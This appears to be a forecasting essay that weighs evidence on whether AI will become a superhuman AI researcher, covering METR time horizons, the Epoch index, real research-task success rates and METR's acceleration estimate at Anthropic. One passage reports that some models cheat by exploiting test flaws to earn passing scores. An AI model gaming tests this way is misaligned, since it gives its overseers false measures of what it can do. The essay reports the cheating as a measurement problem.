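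An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them on this. It carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months at the fastest rate in the table and eight at the slowest. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the slope. If METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

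**The tasks are too clean.** They come with full instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, vague goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR agrees, and says a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

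Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of messiness by scoring tasks on 16 features, such as novelty and the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The average task scored 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task tested. Success rates rose about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, but that evidence covers only 2023 and 2024 and tasks of limited messiness. Companies report lower success rates on their own work than the time horizons suggest. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

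**Some models cheat.** An agent can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR searches for such runs with software, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating runs. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

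**The result depends on which curve is used.** *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the chance of success would then halve with every additional 12 hours, falling to about 1 in 15,000 on a work-month task. METR's curve with β at 1 gives the same agent about a 7% chance. The two curves are much harder to tell apart on short tasks, where most of the data are.

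Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether human time is a steady measure of difficulty for AI. They refitted 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Models crossed that easy stretch after GPT-4, so it may have made the trend since 2023 look too fast. It can't explain the most recent growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours) are both well past the easy stretch, and the horizon doubled about every 97 days between them.

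METR says an exponential fitted its 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-curve, which would level off, because the data showed no sign of a slowdown. That is a fair reason not to estimate where an S-curve would flatten, but it isn't evidence that growth won't flatten, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

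The measured trend also depends on what the model is allowed to do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Under that restriction, leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, which had doubled only about once a year since 2019. Much of the growth in METR's chart therefore seems to come from models reasoning at length and using tools. The growth is still real, since anyone who uses the models can let them do both.

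### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure would depend less on one organisation's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so people can compare models over time even after individual tests become too easy. Epoch's similar index for mathematics shows how such a scale works. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a value a that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function. Epoch estimates θ, b and a together from all the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

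The index can show whether the pace of progress has changed. But its points, unlike hours, have no meaning outside the scale, so a forecaster who uses it to predict a superhuman AI researcher has to add a guess about how many points that would take.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight trend lines, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures. It fitted each line to early data and checked how well the line predicted later models. Progress on the ECI, METR's horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and the mathematics index sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. The best predictor used separate trends for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

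The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a set-up that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have improved as fast.

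A single switch to a faster, steady rate of progress would support extending the recent line, as the table does, but continued acceleration would make every date earlier. Epoch found that several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as a single switch, so it couldn't tell from its data which had happened. More recent figures look fairly steady. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch puts the pace at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

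### What it means when a benchmark fills up

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. METR released its Time Horizon 1.1 tests in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called them "nearly saturated".

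People who expected AI to take many years to solve those mathematics problems were wrong, and they should be less sure about the next supposed barrier. But once a model solves nearly every task in a benchmark, its score gives only a minimum for what it can do, which is why METR's figures above 16 hours meant so little.

A near-perfect benchmark score also doesn't show that AI can do the job the test resembles. Scores tend to reach that level first on tests with checkable answers, because developers can train on similar problems. In one of METR's November tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Judging which test is worth building is closer to what a researcher does than solving a problem someone else has set.

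### Can the growth continue?

Epoch AI lists several changes that came at about the time progress sped up: heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when models answer, and models that write out their reasoning. These changes arrived within a few months of one another, so the trend can't show how much each contributed to the speedup.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that growth in time horizons will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. As an invented example, suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, while the part used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. If that part starts at 3% of the total, it reaches 10% after one year and 33% after two. In the third year it would need 111%, which is impossible, so from then on it can grow only as fast as the total. If time horizons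 had been growing at the same rate as reinforcement learning compute, their doubling time would lengthen from 110 days to 230, which is close to the pace before 2024.

Companies also can't increase the total as fast as they like, because chip factories, data centres and power stations need funding and take years to build. By Genewein's estimates, if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by between 4.5 and 9 a year, so progress would slow but not stop. This may be too optimistic, because researchers found past improvements in algorithms while they had a growing supply of chips for experiments. The cost of running models is also rising at a pace that can't last. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If the bill kept rising by 62% a month, it would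 be more than 300 times as large after a year.

However, the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to almost exactly tenfold growth a year, the rate that *METR Time Horizons* expected to fade. METR also looked for obstacles inside Anthropic, using data that outsiders can't see. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a major bottleneck in the following 12 months. METR said it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. It was more confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. If so, slower growth in compute might not reverse the speed-up, particularly if AI contributes more and more to research.

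A slowdown would also delay later milestones far more than earlier ones. Suppose 50% horizons double every 110 days from Opus 4.6 until the end of 2026 and every 230 days after that. They then reach a work-month in July 2027 instead of March, a delay of about three months, and a work-year in October 2029 instead of April 2028.

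## Check whether test scores carry over to real work

Extending METR's trend line gives a date by which AI could finish tasks like METR's that take a person a month. To predict a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from that date, a forecaster has to assume that a model able to pass well-specified, automatically scored tasks can also do the open-ended work those tasks represent. Employers make a similar assumption when they test applicants. It often holds for people, because someone who can solve hard programming problems can usually also ask a client what they meant, but AI may not have the same mix of abilities.

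Suppose a manager at an AI company asks a researcher to find out why the new model gives worse answers in long conversations. "Worse" could mean several things, so the researcher first has to settle the goal. Some relevant facts may exist only in a colleague's memory of a failed experiment. Testing a single explanation might take days of training, so the researcher can test very few. If the answers then improve, someone still has to judge whether the explanation was right or the improvement was luck. A single bug that ruins a large training run can cost more than hundreds of successful small tasks save.

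A benchmark like METR's removes most of these difficulties by giving full instructions and scoring results automatically. It also counts a disastrous mistake as one failure, the same as a harmless one.

### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how often its agents succeed at tasks from its researchers, grouped by how long each task would probably take a person. For the first set, in September 2026, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those tasks may include much of the work that is hardest to check. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

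The November figures are the share of tasks that agents finished without help. OpenAI estimates that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* is the source for the 46% and 35% figures. Success also varied widely with the kind of work.

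| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Coding comes last here, although many AI benchmarks test it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

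The best-known critique of the benchmark trends uses these data and a similar chart from Google. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks inside the companies only when the task would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. He then estimates the 80% horizon that comparable models would have on METR's test, using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real-work figures. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

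### How well Naam's argument holds up

OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough check with METR's curve from the previous section. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the bands, the curve that passes through both success rates gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

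The 80% row is shaky because it lies far below the shortest band used. Still, it supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon is short and has barely grown. The 50% row shows a doubling time of five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tests. The claim that real-work ability is growing far more slowly than ability on METR's tests therefore depends heavily on requiring 80% success.

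One possible reason for the difference is that some requests fail however capable the agent is, because the request is unclear or a tool is broken. Suppose that, without such requests, an agent would have a 50% horizon of four hours and reach 80% success on one-hour tasks. If 15% of requests are certain to fail, its success rate can't exceed 85%, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon drops much less, to 2 hours 48 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for this, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. But handling unclear requests is also part of the job. A good human researcher would notice the problem and ask, so an agent that spends an afternoon on the wrong question has failed at something a SAR would need to do.

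The choice of tasks could bias the figures either way. Researchers presumably delegate work that they think an agent can manage, which would make success rates higher than they would be across all research. But people also hand over harder work as models improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted a task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. OpenAI's figures understate the improvement if tasks of a given length have also become harder, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

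Human intervention also complicates the comparison. METR's agents work alone from instructions written for unassisted work, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can step in at any moment, perhaps because the agent is failing or out of impatience. Some tasks in which a researcher stepped in might therefore have succeeded without help. Success without help is still the better measure of whether AI could replace researchers, but it is too strict a measure of how useful AI is to them.

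The largest uncertainty is whose working time the hours refer to. METR's task lengths are the time a capable newcomer would need, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own researchers would need, a tenfold correction shrinks the 33-fold gap to about threefold. At METR's latest growth rate, that is about six months of progress instead of a year and a half. The nine-hour benchmark figure is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's real-work figure.

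Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons are much longer than the time an agent can be left alone with real research, though the factor could be 3 or 33. His case for slow growth is weaker, and Google's data can't show how fast horizons grow because they cover only one period. Even if the 50% horizon in the table kept doubling every five months, the faster estimate, it would reach only about 15 hours, or two working days, by the end of 2027. A forecaster who expects a SAR by then has to argue that growth will speed up or that AI can do research as a series of short tasks.

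### Two attempts at a whole research project

Success on separate tasks doesn't show whether an agent can run a project from start to finish. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) tested this with two unpublished papers on AI. The papers' authors wrote down their main research questions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the questions and write a paper. Because the original work was unpublished, the agents couldn't have looked up the results or learned them in training.

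The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed both papers and clearly rejected them. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer pointed out problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, the agents added caveats to their findings rather than trying something else. They also stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

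These are failures of judgement more than of technical skill, and a programming test with a fixed goal could easily miss them. But the study covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on their research, so a human team with six days might have disappointed them too. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had similar results, but both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The study is good evidence that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research in July 2026, but much weaker evidence about what they will be able to do by the end of 2027.

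Software development shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Slower steps elsewhere in the process can explain a difference of this size. If writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while design, review and testing take as long as before, total output rises by 30%. Releases may also lag behind the code or have become larger, so the extra code wasn't necessarily worthless.

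### A large port and the mathematics of autumn 2026

AI has also completed some very large jobs, such as porting the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days. A short time horizon therefore doesn't strictly limit the size of a project, because a large job can consist of many small ones. In a port, the small jobs are unusually easy to check. The old program already shows what the new one has to do, so developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results.

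The mathematics is harder to dismiss, because nobody had a solution to copy. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude calculated how long that series had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

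He published the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis. A day after the announcement, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a wrong argument.

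Other claims from the autumn have had less scrutiny.

| Claim | State of the checking |
|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader version | Alpöge says his method proves it and that he checked it in Lean, but the certificate names only the original hypothesis |
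| Navier–Stokes, a prize problem about the equations for fluids | OpenAI announced a solution, and no outside group is known to have certified it in the same way |
| OpenAI's collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts | Many come with formal proofs, but OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 the day after publication |

In *the work now within reach*, OpenAI describes its Navier–Stokes result as a solution to the prize problem, while Hindustan Times calls it a "forced version", in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Both descriptions can be right, because the official problem allows such a force in a proof that the equations break down. The withdrawn manuscripts are a better reason for caution. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Three out of 722 is a small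 share, but it includes only the failures found in one day.

A correct proof may also be less original than it seems, and Lean can't check originality. In October 2025 OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of a problem list had missed. Zvi describes a more recent dispute over whether an OpenAI paper built new theory or left out earlier work it should have cited. The Riemann Hypothesis, however, was clearly open. A sceptic who thought AI could only handle routine technical work has to give up that view.

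### Why proof suits AI, and what carries over to AI research

Formal proof avoids nearly all the difficulties in the long conversations example. The goal is exact and never changes. The context is in a library the model can read. A program checks each attempt without a human, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing power.

The checker also makes low reliability acceptable. If a model has a 1% chance of proving something on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success:

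1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Lean rejects the failed attempts and keeps the proof. Without a checker, someone would have to find the roughly three correct arguments among the same 300 attempts. A model can therefore prove a famous theorem and still be unreliable at an ordinary task it gets only one chance to do.

Other sciences often lack a checker like this. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "machine-verified", but it describes the physics results from the same ten days as a "candidate" framework for quantum gravity and a "proposed" definition of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. A computer can check the algebra in a theory of gravity, but physicists need observations to learn whether the theory is true.

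AI research falls in between. If the goal is to make a training program run faster without changing its output, a computer can time every version and compare the results. A company could test thousands of ideas this way, and each success would make the next model cheaper to train. The mathematics results make it more plausible that AI could find improvements here that people have missed. This is the "narrow" progress that Cunningham and colleagues think could drive the feedback loop even if AI's usefulness elsewhere lagged.

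Many experiments are less convenient. A training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and no company can afford to repeat its largest training run 300 times. Researchers have to choose a few ideas to test at full scale, so judgement matters more. OpenAI's staff credited people with the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that one pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are only a few people's recollections, but they describe the kind of open-ended work that benchmarks leave out.

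### How to tell what kind of task a claim rests on

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A reader could easily mistake this for a claim that AI can now do a junior researcher's job.

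A few questions help to show how much such a claim covers:

- **Who defined the task?** "Well-defined" means that someone has already turned a vague problem into a clear one. In many projects that is a large part of the research.
- **Who or what decided that the AI had succeeded?** A proof checker is very hard to fool. An AI classifier that reads transcripts is much less reliable, and it may miss mistakes that a specialist would catch.
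- **How many attempts did the AI get?** One success in 300 is plenty if a computer can pick it out, and useless if a person has to read all 300.
- **How much did people help?** OpenAI's definition includes human direction, and in its own data most of the longer successes needed at least one intervention.
- **What would a mistake cost?** An average success rate treats a typo and a ruined training run as equal failures.

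By these tests, the intern claim is about AI that does tasks someone else has chosen and specified. A SAR would also have to choose the tasks. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what its agents wrote. That fraction may understate the agents' role, since a decision about what to study next can take a single sentence. But OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

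## Measure how much AI is speeding up AI research

AI that can't run a research project alone can still speed up the people who do. If it speeds them up enough, trends such as METR's time horizon will steepen, and a date that now looks too early could turn out right. A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 may depend on this speedup, because current trends may be too slow to produce one by then.

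People who say that AI has made a company faster may mean any of four things: the company is writing more code, its researchers are each getting more done (uplift), the company as a whole is producing more research, or its models are improving at a higher rate (acceleration). The figures published in 2026 for Anthropic were roughly 8 times for code, 12 times for individual uplift and 2 times for the rate of improvement, so a headline about the company could use any of them.

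AI can greatly increase how much code researchers write without speeding up AI progress. At a hypothetical company, 100 researchers get a coding agent, and the amount of code they write triples. Much of the extra code is long-winded or tests ideas that nobody would have bothered with before, so each researcher's useful work rises by only 50%. They now design 150 experiments a week instead of 100, but the company's chips can run only 120, so research output rises by 20%. Because the easy discoveries have already been made, 120 experiments now yield as much progress as 100 did a year ago, and the models improve at the same rate as before.

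The reverse is also possible, because a company's models can improve faster without AI's help if it hires more people or buys more chips.

### Trials and surveys of individual workers

The best-controlled evidence is about individuals, and it is old. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They used models from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. But they misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their own work, which is a good reason to distrust surveys.

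METR reported new data on developers in February 2026, but the experiment had developed a selection problem. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they didn't join the trial or didn't submit tasks they would dislike doing by hand. The results suggested a speed-up, but METR couldn't reliably estimate its size.

The bias from missing tasks can be large. Suppose a developer has 20 hours of work, and AI would halve the time needed for ten of those hours but not change the other ten. The true saving is five hours, or 25%. If the developer submits only two of the hours that AI would help with, along with the ten it wouldn't, the trial covers 12 hours of work. AI saves one of those hours, so the measured saving is about 8%.

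Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they depend on people's guesses. The LessWrong user wunan cites an Anthropic system card (a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks) in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of over 3. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If nine people say 2 and one says 12, the median is 2 but the mean is 3.

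Such answers are also hard to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that if Anthropic meant a claim of fourfold productivity literally, it would have to consider its AI as valuable as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, even in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may only mean that the tasks they hand to Claude get done four times as fast.

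By October 2026 the reported numbers were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures came partly from informal polls on Slack. Infobae reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the whole company's.

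METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cited the survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since. It added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially *before* automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that such a speed-up was probably happening.

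### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 were eight times their earlier level. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware reports from the same announcement that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that on a test of making training code run faster, Anthropic's models went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold one in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited any of these figures.

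Thomas Kwa, who led METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, thinks the eightfold rise is still very informative. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as code from before 2025, and applies several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and research needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher could at most spend all their time on the other work, which would double both the research and the code it needs. A reader of Kwa's post worked out that the amount of useful code could therefore never more than double. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, for instance by running many experiments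 instead of thinking hard about a few, or much of the extra code is of little use.

Economists often model flexible proportions like this:

research = codeᵃ × other workᵇ, with a + b = 1

The exponent a is the share of time that used to go into code. If that share was half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. If it was a third, eight times as much code gives exactly twice as much research.

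The argument's weak point is its assumption about the value of the code. If half of the code is useless, the useful amount has risen only fourfold, and the two results fall to 2 and 1.6. Another reader said that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion and that only Claude checked his mathematics. His argument makes a twofold uplift in mid-2026 plausible but does not establish it.

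### METR's investigation at Anthropic

None of this measures whether the models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt to find out. METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, although it could use Anthropic's models for free.

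Zvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* presents METR's conclusions at length. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, data on how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and internal documents on what AI had contributed without human help. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

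The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

A steady rise on an index of this kind corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so doubling the rate has a larger effect than it may seem to. A horizon that used to double every eight months would now double every four, growing eightfold in a year instead of a little under threefold.

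Including unreleased models changes the result. METR's data included three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models. Zvi writes that with public models alone, someone could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

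The estimate also depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, which is wider than the official interval. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

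METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and the unpublished data. It thinks that in October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view, according to a German translation of the report on uncutnews.ch. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growth in compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it is much less sure of its finding that no major bottleneck lies ahead in the next 12 months.

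### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The index is growing at 1.9 times the old rate, so the extra growth is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that would be 0.72. With AI as the only cause of acceleration, Anthropic would therefore be improving its models at about 1.7 times the old rate.

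| Growth compared with the old rate | If AI causes half of the extra | If AI causes 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (high end) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The 80% is a guess about October 2026, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so applying it to the whole year probably overstates AI's effect. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period, so the speed-up would be larger compared with a company that had no AI.

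METR lists reasons why its figure of 1.9 could be too low or too high. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, more research tasks may soon be automated, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. It could be too high because AECI favours tasks that a computer can check, and because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make normal progress look fast. If Anthropic's normal rate were 25% higher than the baseline METR used, 1.9 would fall to 1.5.

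The report also covers only Anthropic, so METR's estimate doesn't measure the whole industry. OpenAI's own data showed only a small increase in its rate of progress, though AI could be helping Anthropic more than OpenAI.

### Why staff can report 12 when the index shows 2

Staff who report a 12-fold uplift don't necessarily contradict an index that is rising twice as fast. The connection is Amdahl's law, a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for estimating how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine:

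overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. For research, f is a share of the *critical path*, the chain of steps that determines how long a project takes. Speeding up work that isn't on this path doesn't make the project finish sooner.

A 100-day project might involve 52 days of coding and analysis and 48 days of waiting for training runs, meeting colleagues and deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, that work takes a little over four days, but the rest still takes 48. The whole project then takes about 52 days, which is 1.9 times as fast.

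| Share of the critical path that AI speeds up | 6-fold uplift | 12-fold uplift | That work becomes instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 5.7 | 10 |

When AI affects half of the path, doubling the uplift from 6 to 12 barely increases the overall speed-up. The doubling in self-reports between Mythos 5 and its successor is therefore compatible with Anthropic speeding up very little. Extending AI's help to more of the path matters far more. With a 12-fold uplift, going from half of the path to three quarters raises the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 3.2. We should expect this kind of change if AI begins to choose experiments well, instead of only writing and running them.

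The calculation shows only that the two numbers can both be right. Nobody has published the share of Anthropic's critical path that AI speeds up, and 52% is the value that makes the two numbers agree. AECI also measures how good the models are, not how many projects Anthropic completes. If each project now yields a smaller improvement than it used to, AI would have to speed up research by a factor of more than 1.9 to produce the observed growth.

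### Other explanations for the steeper trend

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist makes the most interesting criticism of METR's explanation. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, but they did by a similar amount in late 2025. So perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

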